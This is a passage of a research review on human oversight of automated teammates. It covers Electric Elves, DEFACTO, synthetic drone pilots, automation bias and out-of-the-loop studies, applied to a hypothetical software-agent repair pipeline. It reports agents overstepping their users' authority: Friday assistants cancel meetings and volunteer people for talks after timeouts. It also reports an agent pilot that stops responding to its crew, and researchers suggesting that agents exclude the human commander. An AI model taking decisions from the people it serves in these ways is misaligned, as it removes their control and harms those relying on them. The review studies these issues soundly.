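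A designer therefore has to choose between a quick answer and a correct one. The experiment measured only diagnosis, and Sellner and colleagues point out that a wrong diagnosis can waste time on the wrong repair, so accuracy may matter more than the response times suggest. The participants also had an easier job than many real operators, because they chose from seven kinds of failure they had already seen. A programmer called in to fix the gift-card bug may face a problem nobody has listed.

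The same choice arises in software. In Fang and colleagues' training system, a shorter transcript would be quicker for the novice to read, but it might leave out the step where the mistake began. The cause of a failed docking in the robot experiment was usually visible within seconds of the request, whereas the planner in a software pipeline may have made the crucial mistake an hour earlier.

### Failures that don't trigger a request

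When robots request help, they can alert the operator only to failures that their software can detect. Robots still have this problem twenty years later, although methods for requesting help have improved.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a real robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the objects it identified, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did three 10-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed thresholds, and one with alerts from a trained model. A fixed-threshold alert went off if, for example, the robot moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds. The trained model's alerts also depended on whether a person's help was likely to be useful in that situation. The Carnegie Mellon rule had estimated this only from past attempts at the same task.

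| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The trained model did better while interrupting the operator less, so a good method of asking for help can make people more useful. But it still produced about one alert a minute from a single robot, so three robots would interrupt the operator about every 20 seconds. Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots sharing one operator's attention to future work.

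A failure that looks like normal work is harder to catch. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In it, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each. In one tunnel, the robot never got stuck before the critical point, where it chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake, even though supervising the robot was their only task.

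The same study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, suggests that a willing operator may not be enough. After the novices intervened, the robot covered no more ground than it would have alone, though the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators. The experienced operators were better at helping the robot, but there were only five of them. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, while the more experienced ones were more likely to step in without a request.

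Newer robots often make wrong choices too. *Body and Soul* (2026) examines robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It estimates that 43% of their failures involve a decision error, such as picking the wrong object (24%) or losing track of the task's order or progress (19%). An alarm for stuck robots may never go off when a robot smoothly inserts the wrong beam.

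Better detectors can catch some of these errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents one that checks whether the robot's actions have become erratic and whether the task is making progress, according to a model that interprets images. But the detector isn't guaranteed to catch a failure, and there may be kinds of failure that neither check covers.

Shared initiative lets an operator act on a failure that the software has missed. Sellner and colleagues recommend it when the software can't detect most failures. But someone has to watch, so the advantage of having one person help many robots largely disappears. Even a dedicated operator will probably miss some failures, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

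### Controlling a robot without controlling the plan

The robots still under software control have to keep working with the one the operator has taken over. If she uses the Crane to brace a node, the Roving Eye tracks the Crane's position, and the Mobile Manipulator brings the beam once the software detects that the node is secure. The operator can move the Crane however she likes, because the software checks only whether the task is complete.

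The team loses coordination if the operator does another task first, undoes earlier work, or changes the plan. The software assumed that she would complete the assigned task and immediately return control. Simmons and colleagues call this "by no means a safe assumption," because she might give up, do additional work, or leave the parts in a position from which the next task can't start.

In 2007, the operator also could not give the robots higher-level instructions, such as to use a different node or build the left side of the frame first. She could only take complete control of a robot. The researchers planned to add such instructions, and software that could work out what the operator was trying to do and adjust to it.

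The operator could take any role in the team, but taking over one robot didn't let her make a fairly simple decision about the work as a whole. If she saw a good reason to build the left side first, for example, she could take over the Crane and brace a node on the left, but the Mobile Manipulator would still follow the original order. To change the order, she would have to control all three robots herself, which amounts to remote control and takes much longer.

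The team's designers had fixed the order of the tasks in advance, so that decision belonged to no role. This is a problem for the argument that substitution keeps people in control, which assumes that every decision belongs to some role. The operator passed the effect test for individual tasks, since she could decide whether a particular beam went in properly, but she had very little effect on the plan.

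The gift-card pipeline is better in one respect: it has a planner whose role a person can take. But a programmer who takes the coder's role can still have the same problem as the operator. If she finds that she must fix the refund code before the gift-card bug, she can fix both, but the tester will still check her work against the original plan. She needs a way to send the plan back for revision, or to change it herself and have the tester and reviewer work from the new version.

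## Early teams that mixed people and software agents

The Carnegie Mellon robots asked for help from an operator whose job was to answer. A few years earlier, researchers at the University of Southern California had built a system called Electric Elves for office staff, who were often too busy to answer its questions. It ran day and night for more than six months around 2000 and had about fifteen agents, including a personal assistant called Friday for each of nine people.

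The software agent Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, tracked its user's location and bid on her behalf when the group needed someone to give a research talk. Most often, it had to judge whether she would get to a meeting on time. Her own estimate was usually better, but asking for it interrupted her, and her colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

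### When Friday waited and when it didn't

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday, a software assistant, failed. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked its user what she wanted done. From her answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to leave the decision to her. If the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, and colleagues who turned up for meetings wasted their time because they heard nothing.

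The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but once the system was running all the time it made some embarrassing mistakes:

- One Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
- The same user's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.
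- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Users' authority to decide expired at the five-minute limit, often without their noticing. Someone away from her desk might not know that Friday had asked her anything. Scerri and colleagues point out that when an agent hands over a decision by email, it may lack confirmation that the person has read the message.

### Asking, buying time and deciding

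They solved this by planning several steps ahead. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of actions that the agent works through until someone makes the decision. In their notation, *H* means the human has control, *A* means the agent decides, and *D* is a change to the team's arrangements that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. The five-minute limit is *H*(5)*A*. A longer strategy, *H*(5)*DH*(15)*A*, asks the user, postpones the meeting if she hasn't replied in five minutes, gives her another fifteen, and then lets Friday decide.

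To compare strategies, the model uses four quantities:

- *EQ*(*t*), the decision quality, is the expected value of the decision that a particular person or agent would make at time *t*. It takes into account both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
- *P*(*t*) is the chance of a reply at time *t*. Adding up these chances from the start gives the chance of a reply by time *t*.
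- *W*(*t*) is the cost to the team of having no decision until time *t*. It never falls, and it stops rising at some deadline.
- Each *D* has a fixed cost, but it moves the team further from the deadline, so waiting becomes cheaper for a while.

The expected value of a strategy without a *D* is the sum of *P*(*t*) × (*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) over all possible decision times, or the integral if time is continuous. A good decision can therefore be worth less than a prompt, mediocre one if it arrives late.

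In an invented example, a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 4 if Friday guesses. The user is at her desk and has a 60% chance of replying within five minutes. Waiting subtracts 1 from the decision's value if she replies in that time and 2 if she doesn't. If she hasn't replied, Friday can decide for her or keep waiting. She will reply eventually, but waiting will have subtracted a total of 12 by then. Friday can also postpone the meeting for fifteen minutes, which subtracts another 1. She then has a 75% chance of replying, and waiting subtracts nothing more.

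- *H*(5)*A* is worth 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (4 − 2) = 6.2.
- *H*(5)*DH*(15)*A* is worth 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × [0.75 × (10 − 2 − 1) + 0.25 × (4 − 2 − 1)] = 7.6.

The table adds two more strategies and two more situations. In one situation, the user is away from her desk and has only a 10% chance of replying in either period. In the other, she is at her desk, but Friday's guess is worth −10 because Friday might cancel a meeting with the director.

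| Strategy | At her desk | Away from her desk | At her desk, bad guess costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately (*A*) | 4.0 | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| Ask and keep waiting (*H*) | 4.6 | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| Ask, then decide (*H*(5)*A*) | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Ask, postpone, ask again, then decide (*H*(5)*DH*(15)*A*) | 7.6 | 2.3 | 6.2 |

If the user is away, Friday does best by deciding immediately. The simple time limit works reasonably well when the user is at her desk but is nearly useless when a bad guess would do a lot of harm. Scerri and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures of their own five-minute limit, saying that it works if the agent decides about as well as the user and fails badly if the agent decides much worse.

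They also showed that an agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the person decide. If a reply is equally likely at every moment and the cost of waiting rises steadily, that point never comes, so an agent that has asked should keep waiting. They found that buying time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person very likely to reply will soon do so anyway, and one very unlikely to reply won't use the extra time.

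In the office, users took an average of five minutes to reply when Friday used a dialog box on their computer, an hour when it used their handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they would give a talk. Friday therefore had to change strategy as its user moved around, and it did so using a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning actions whose results are uncertain. The researchers report that the new version made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions, but they were judging a system they used themselves.

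For most decisions in Electric Elves, the model selected strategies that ended with the agent deciding. Under these strategies, the user had authority only until the software calculated that waiting longer for her would do too much harm. Some users wanted a firmer guarantee that they would make certain decisions, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid Friday to take an action or require it to take one. A user could, for example, forbid it to cancel a meeting with the director. She then kept authority over that decision without having to watch for it, though her colleagues might have to wait longer.

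### Robots, agents and people on one team

The same group next gave robots personal software assistants. *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate* (Scerri, Johnson and colleagues) describes a team for responding to earthquakes. Software agents drove fire trucks around a simulated city and a person played the fire chief, while a real robot and a human paramedic searched a real building for trapped people. Each member had a proxy, a program that handled routine coordination with the others. *Team Oriented Programming and Proxy Agents* (Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues, 2003) introduced an improved proxy called Machinetta for larger teams.

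The designers wrote a plan as a list of roles and the constraints between them. A plan for fighting a fire might have separate roles for checking the building for civilians, making sure the gas is off and spraying water. The proxies worked out who would do each job and who needed to know about it.

The early proxies gave a role to the first volunteer, who could be a poor choice. Later ones held auctions, which needed too many messages in a large team. The earthquake team's proxies first assigned a role by a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest capable member. The holder could then pass it on. For example, a robot that found an injured person it couldn't help could offer the role to the paramedic and take over the paramedic's search. If several roles needed the same few people, the proxies could leave the whole set to a command center.

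Machinetta later passed roles between teammates as tokens. Each token specified the minimum capability that the role required (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005, *The DEFACTO System*). A proxy could keep the token if its team member had the capability and resources for the role. Otherwise, it passed the token to a teammate.

Like MetaGPT's switch, a proxy lets the rest of the team deal with a person and a machine in much the same way. The proxy also accounts for how burdensome it is to contact the member it represents and how likely that member is to respond, whereas MetaGPT stops until the person types something.

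Machinetta's users still had limited influence on the team as a whole. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues write in *The Future of Disaster Response* that the proxies made "the overwhelming majority of coordination decisions" and referred only key ones to team members. In their example, the person who would have to enter a burning building should decide whether to accept that role. A paramedic who makes that decision may still have no say in which buildings the team searches first. The Carnegie Mellon operator had a similar problem with the order of the beams.

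### When the person made the team worse

DEFACTO, a disaster-response system built on Machinetta, gave a person the more influential role of incident commander. She sent fire engines to burning buildings in a simulated city, where uncontained fires spread. An agent drove each engine, and the agents could also divide the fires among themselves.

Schurr and colleagues compared the agents working alone with three ways of involving a person:

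- The person made all the assignments.
- Each agent tried to handle a task itself and passed it to the person if it couldn't do so immediately.
- The whole team of agents tried first, and the person got only the tasks that none of them could take.

Three volunteers tried each arrangement with teams of four, six and ten engines. Each volunteer did three 15-minute runs of every combination, for a total of 27 runs per person. The score was the number of buildings saved.

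With four engines, the arrangements that involved a person did better than the agents alone. With ten, for two of the three volunteers, the agents alone did better than every arrangement that involved the person. The agents alone saved more buildings each time the team grew. Two of the volunteers, when sharing the work with the agents, saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, but their results recovered with ten.

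Earlier work by some of the same researchers had suggested that involving a person always helped. To explain why it might not, Schurr and colleagues used a model in which the person makes better assignments than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. Once the person reaches that limit, extra engines add little, while agents working alone can use all of them. This explains why the person's advantage disappears in large teams, but not why some teams got worse with six engines and then recovered, which the researchers left for future work.

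Lack of information may be part of the answer. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) note in *RIAACT* that a person may have a good overall view of a problem but lack accurate, timely information about each agent's surroundings. The volunteers had only a flat map. In a separate test, 20 people used the map to assign engines to two burning buildings, and 90% changed their assignments after seeing the same scene in 3D. Nobody checked whether the new assignments were better, but the map clearly left out things people thought were important.

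With only three volunteers and three runs per combination, chance could account for some of these patterns. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that substituting a person into a role preserves human control. The commander had authority, and her assignments affected how many buildings burned, but she apparently could not direct a larger team well.

Schurr and colleagues concluded that the agents should choose how much to involve the person, and even exclude her in extreme cases. They suggest estimating her ability by letting her direct a small team and comparing her results with those of the agents alone. This is reasonable if the only goal is to save buildings, but they also argue that people must be allowed to make some decisions for moral or political reasons, and the number of buildings saved doesn't show which decisions those are. A commander might send an engine to a hospital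 that the agents count as one building, and her score would be lower because she used her judgment. In their later paper, they take the more cautious position that a team should neither blindly accept nor blindly reject what a person tells it.

People don't always want this kind of authority. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had participants build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Either the participant assigned all the tasks, the participant chose only their own and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything. People preferred to let the robot assign everything, though the researchers had expected them to like the middle option best, and the team also worked more smoothly that way. Participants with more control tended to give themselves too much of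 the work.

This evidence comes from scheduling a low-stakes job, and a fire commander may feel differently about giving up control. But it suggests that some people will decline a role designed to keep them in control.

### An agent in the pilot's role

Researchers in Arizona studied the reverse substitution, putting an agent in a job that a person normally did. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about the next target. The pilot and photographer agreed on a suitable height and speed, and the photographer then told the others whether the picture was good. The crew members communicated only by text.

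The main experiment compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. In the first, a software agent was the pilot. In the second, the pilot was an inexperienced person like the rest of the crew. In the third, an experimenter was the pilot and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each.

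| Average result | Agent pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with an agent pilot did about as well overall as those with a novice, with no statistically significant difference in mission scores. But the crews with the agent took longer to get a good photograph at each target, and the agent was a worse pilot than the novices. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that an agent could be a full teammate but needs to get better at teamwork.

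The mission scores probably overstate the agent's performance. In four of its missions, the agent stopped interacting with the crew, even though its human teammates were sending it clear, timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing data and replaced them with statistical estimates. A real crew would have had a drone whose pilot had stopped responding, so the comparison leaves out what were probably the agent's worst failures.

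Before the agent worked with people, it averaged 889 over 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the novices' average, but it averaged only 608 with human partners. A company that tested the gift-card shop's coder agent only alongside other agents could likewise overestimate how well it would work with people.

The people also had to adapt to the agent. It was a hand-built model of human thinking with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it had trouble with the many ways people phrased things. The researchers therefore gave its human partners a template for their messages. A person in MetaGPT has to adapt in a similar way, by writing like a model. A modern language model would have much less trouble with free text than this agent did.

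### Information that nobody asked for

The more interesting weakness was in how crew members shared information. Members can "push" information by offering it before anyone asks, or "pull" it by asking. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues found that all-human crews pushed more and pulled less as they gained experience. They report that crews with an agent pilot relied more on pulling and didn't make this shift.

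The counts only partly support that description. Crews with an agent pilot offered fewer status updates and repeated more requests, but they also asked about one another's status less often than the other crews did. They asked about 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for the novice crews. The novice crews' figure fell to 7.4 by the last mission, while the agent crews' stayed almost the same. It may be more accurate to say that the agent crews communicated less and didn't change their habits.

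These habits mattered when something unexpected happened, such as the appearance of a new target. Crews with an expert pilot had about four times the odds of dealing with such a problem that novice crews had. The agent crews did slightly worse than the novices, though not significantly. A related analysis, *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, links the agent crews' difficulties to rigidity, meaning that they reorganized their communication and control of the drone less as conditions changed.

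Only the crews with the expert pilot improved their mission scores with practice, which shows how much one member can help the others. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the job as those in the other crews, but the pilot made sure that each of them had the right information at the right time. The pilot was an experimenter who followed a script but also knew the task well, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the script from that of experience. If much of the benefit came from the script, designers could program an agent to follow it.

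Beliefs about a teammate may also affect how people communicate. In the earlier experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the 20 crews that theirs was a computer. Those crews made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 from the other crews. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a greater need for control, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and 90% of the people who had been told their pilot was a computer said afterward that they had suspected a human. The two groups performed about equally well, but across all the crews, those that made more suggestions tended to do worse at the targets.

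A person in a mixed team learns about problems in large part from teammates who volunteer information. If the programmer takes the tester's role in the gift-card pipeline, a good human coder might tell her that the refund code looked fragile. With an agent that delivers only the required output, she would have to ask, and she is unlikely to ask about refunds unless she already suspects a problem there.

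## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over

People can look for information that an AI teammate doesn't volunteer, but laboratory experiments suggest that they look less carefully when a machine is already looking, and understand less when a machine is making the decisions. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over a task that automation has been doing for them. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, so that people miss what the aid misses and follow its wrong advice. A programmer who takes over the coder's role halfway through a repair mainly faces the out-of-the-loop problem, while one who reviews an agent's finished repair mainly faces automation bias.

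### Taking over after a breakdown

Bainbridge argued that operators become less able to understand and control a process when they only monitor it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested a version of this idea. People chose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The experiment varied how much of the decision the program made.

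| Level | What the program did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing | Chose the route |
| Decision support | Recommended a route | Chose, with the recommendation in view |
| Consent | Chose a route | Had to agree before the choice took effect |
| Veto | Chose a route and went ahead | Could stop it |
| Full automation | Chose a route and went ahead | Watched |

The consent and veto levels match the two neighboring steps that Baum and Laux use to distinguish a gate from a switch.

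The program then broke down, and people had to navigate by themselves. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and the delay was longest after full automation. They also had poorer situation awareness. They took in the on-screen information about as well as everyone else, but they understood less of what it meant for their decision.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and the change in feedback people receive when a machine acts for them. They concluded that a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone choosing a route compares the options and remembers why she rejected some of them, which someone watching a program choose doesn't need to do. People's ratings of their own workload didn't differ reliably between the levels, so it seems unlikely that the slower people were simply overloaded.

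If this explanation is right, it creates a problem for substituting a human in the middle of a run. Even if the programmer reads a full record of what the coder agent did, she will not have weighed any of the choices herself. She would know which function the agent changed but might not know why it left the neighboring one alone.

### Which decisions are costly to automate

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, including that of Endsley and Kiris, to find out whether this pattern holds more generally. It divided automation into four stages, which are easy to recognize in the gift-card repair:

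1. Acquiring information, such as collecting customers' complaints and payment records.
2. Analyzing it, such as working out where the code calculates the wrong amount.
3. Selecting an action, such as choosing one of three possible repairs.
4. Carrying it out, such as changing the code.

A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers more or later stages, or does more of the work within a stage.

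The experiments measured very different things, from the time it took to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by results, and treated results as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

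τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. Three systems make three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two of them and falls in the third, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
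| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and make recovery worse. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The method discards the size of every effect, so a designer can't tell from a τ of −0.34 whether people who took over were two seconds or two minutes slower.

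The drawbacks of automation seemed to increase most sharply between the second stage, in which the machine only analyzed the situation, and the third, in which it also selected the action. In six experiments that compared systems below and above this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured recovery.

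*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* tested the common assumption that a medium degree of automation would provide most of the benefits while keeping people involved enough to take over. The meta-analysis found no such safe level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. It recommended leaving people part of the work of choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

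Some experiments don't fit the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley also worked on, 30 people controlled a simulated process at various levels of automation and dealt with several failures. Overall, the level of automation was almost unrelated to how well they recovered (τ = 0.03), and situation awareness was, if anything, better at higher levels. People also found the more automated versions more demanding. A single scale of automation may hide important differences in what the person is left to do.

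For the gift-card shop, the meta-analysis suggests that a programmer will be better prepared to take over if agents gather the evidence and locate the bug but she chooses the repair, which is close to the planner's role. But all 18 experiments dealt with a single person and an automated system. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a silent defect, and the coder agent can keep producing code after it has gone wrong.

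### Missing what the aid misses

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick studied what happens when the automation keeps running but makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail the experiment the three published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into a red zone.

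Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The researchers warned students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students who followed a wrong instruction did so despite having instruments they knew to be accurate.

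| Average number of events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

For the six events the aid didn't announce, the researchers counted any response, because they wanted to know whether students had noticed. The last figure for the group without the aid follows from the reported totals, since those students had no wrong instructions to follow. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

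If all events count equally, the aid still helped overall. Students who used it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If they had relied on it just as heavily at any error rate, the gains and losses would have canceled out when it was wrong about 20% of the time. But if each event the aid got wrong had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the students with the aid would have done worse overall. The same could happen to a company if a tester agent caught a hundred trivial mistakes but missed one that overcharged customers.

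Students underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing 81% when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. These correlations come from only 39 people and can't establish causation.

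The experiment also suggests that the notice test is harder to pass than it may seem. Each student had all the information she needed on one screen and full authority to act on it. Likewise, a reviewer who is shown every relevant file could notice a defect, but she may still look mainly where the agents have pointed.

### Reviewing suggestions from AI

Newer studies have found similar problems with AI systems, though task design matters a lot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control which ones were wrong.

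The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

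People who had to supply a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. On balance they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for other factors. Neither group did much better than the 57% a person would have scored by rejecting all seven suggestions.

This result is awkward for pipelines in which anyone who rejects an agent's work must then do it themselves. The programmer reviewing the gift-card repair needs to write only a sentence if she can send it back to the coder agent, but may need an afternoon if she has to write the replacement. Just having to type a number was enough to make Beck and colleagues' participants object less often.

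They caught most superficial errors, including 82% of suggestions with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of suggestions that misapplied the reporting rules. For one correct suggestion that required understanding two ways of accounting for electricity, accuracy was 21%. The refund error in the gift-card repair is more like these last two cases, because the code looks fine to someone who doesn't know how refunds should work.

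Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI. People more skeptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones. This doesn't mean that making people more skeptical would improve their reviews. Skeptics also did better partly because more than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong. With a more reliable AI, unnecessary rejections would matter more.

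### Doctors and AI advice

The AI systems in medical studies are often much more accurate, so the balance between benefit and harm is different. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but almost half of the remaining mistakes were due to automation bias, so the AI's advice also caused some new errors.

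In a 2023 experiment with mammograms, wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Training in the use of AI may not prevent such errors either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI six written cases and suggestions from a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose suggestions were all correct.

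These studies test whether doctors catch mistakes while the AI is running, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform when it is switched off again. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after doctors at four Polish centers began using it to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterward.

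This is some of the most direct evidence that regular use of AI can weaken an expert's unaided performance, and the change took only months. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't fully correct for. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become used to waiting for the highlight. The distinction matters for substitution because a programmer who has lost the habit of searching for defects might recover it in a morning, whereas one who has forgotten how the payment system works will need longer.

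### Adding a second person

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that adding a second person made no significant difference to how often participants missed events or followed wrong instructions. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of simulator. Averaged over all the conditions, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid didn't announce. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

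The second student had a separate task of solving 75 multiplication problems, and only the first could press the buttons. A partner who only watched the instruments might have helped more. But even that partner might have helped less than expected because, as Aviation Today mentions, people tend to make less effort when they share a task, and they may treat an automated aid as another member of the group.

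Skitka also varied what students heard beforehand. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.3, and those who also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6. Only the explanation of the bias produced a reliable improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and nothing reduced the number of missed events.

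A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, but no message appears when the aid misses an event, so the person can catch the miss only by continuing to watch everything. In the gift-card pipeline, a warning about automation bias might make the reviewer look harder at the repair in front of her, but it probably wouldn't lead her to think of a test that nobody had written.

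### Holding people accountable

Companies often try to solve the problem by making a named person responsible, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable to the researchers for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same connection between feeling accountable and checking in both students and commercial pilots.

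Feeling accountable may make people check, or careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that holding students accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy reduced automation bias. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, stressing that users were responsible for the final decision was less effective, but showing them how a candidate scored on several factors instead of a single overall score helped.

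In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus was small, at £0.75, and went only to the top tenth. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to make much difference. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rules for refunds can't see that the code breaks them, so she would fail the capacity test even if she were offered a bonus or threatened with blame.

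Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that hadn't been there. This is a reason to be careful with people's recollections in reviews after an incident. A programmer who sincerely recalls checking the refund tests may be remembering what she normally does.

### Deciding first and practicing with failures

Designers can try to counter passive processing by making people commit to a decision before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this alongside two other designs that slowed people down, one of which showed the AI's advice only on request. The 199 participants used a simulated AI to help them choose which ingredients to replace in meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. People also tended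 to dislike the designs that helped them most.

In a pipeline, a reviewer who decides on her own answer before seeing the agent's comes close to replacing the agent. If she wrote an entire gift-card repair first, she would have an excellent basis for comparison but would save no time. She could instead list what she thinks a correct repair must do before opening the agent's version, which would probably protect her from some of its assumptions.

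Practice with failures has had partial success too. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some people experience rare failures while they were learning to use an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. They later checked more of the information behind its advice than the others did, but not all of it. Only 24 people took part, and none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so it is unclear how much such practice would improve recovery.

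Encountering failures doesn't seem to be enough to make people more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people whose first three suggestions were wrong did no better on the remaining tables than people whose first three were correct. Someone who accepts a wrong figure without noticing the mistake has no reason to become more careful. A company that plants defects in its agents' code to train reviewers would therefore have to show the reviewers afterward which defects they missed.

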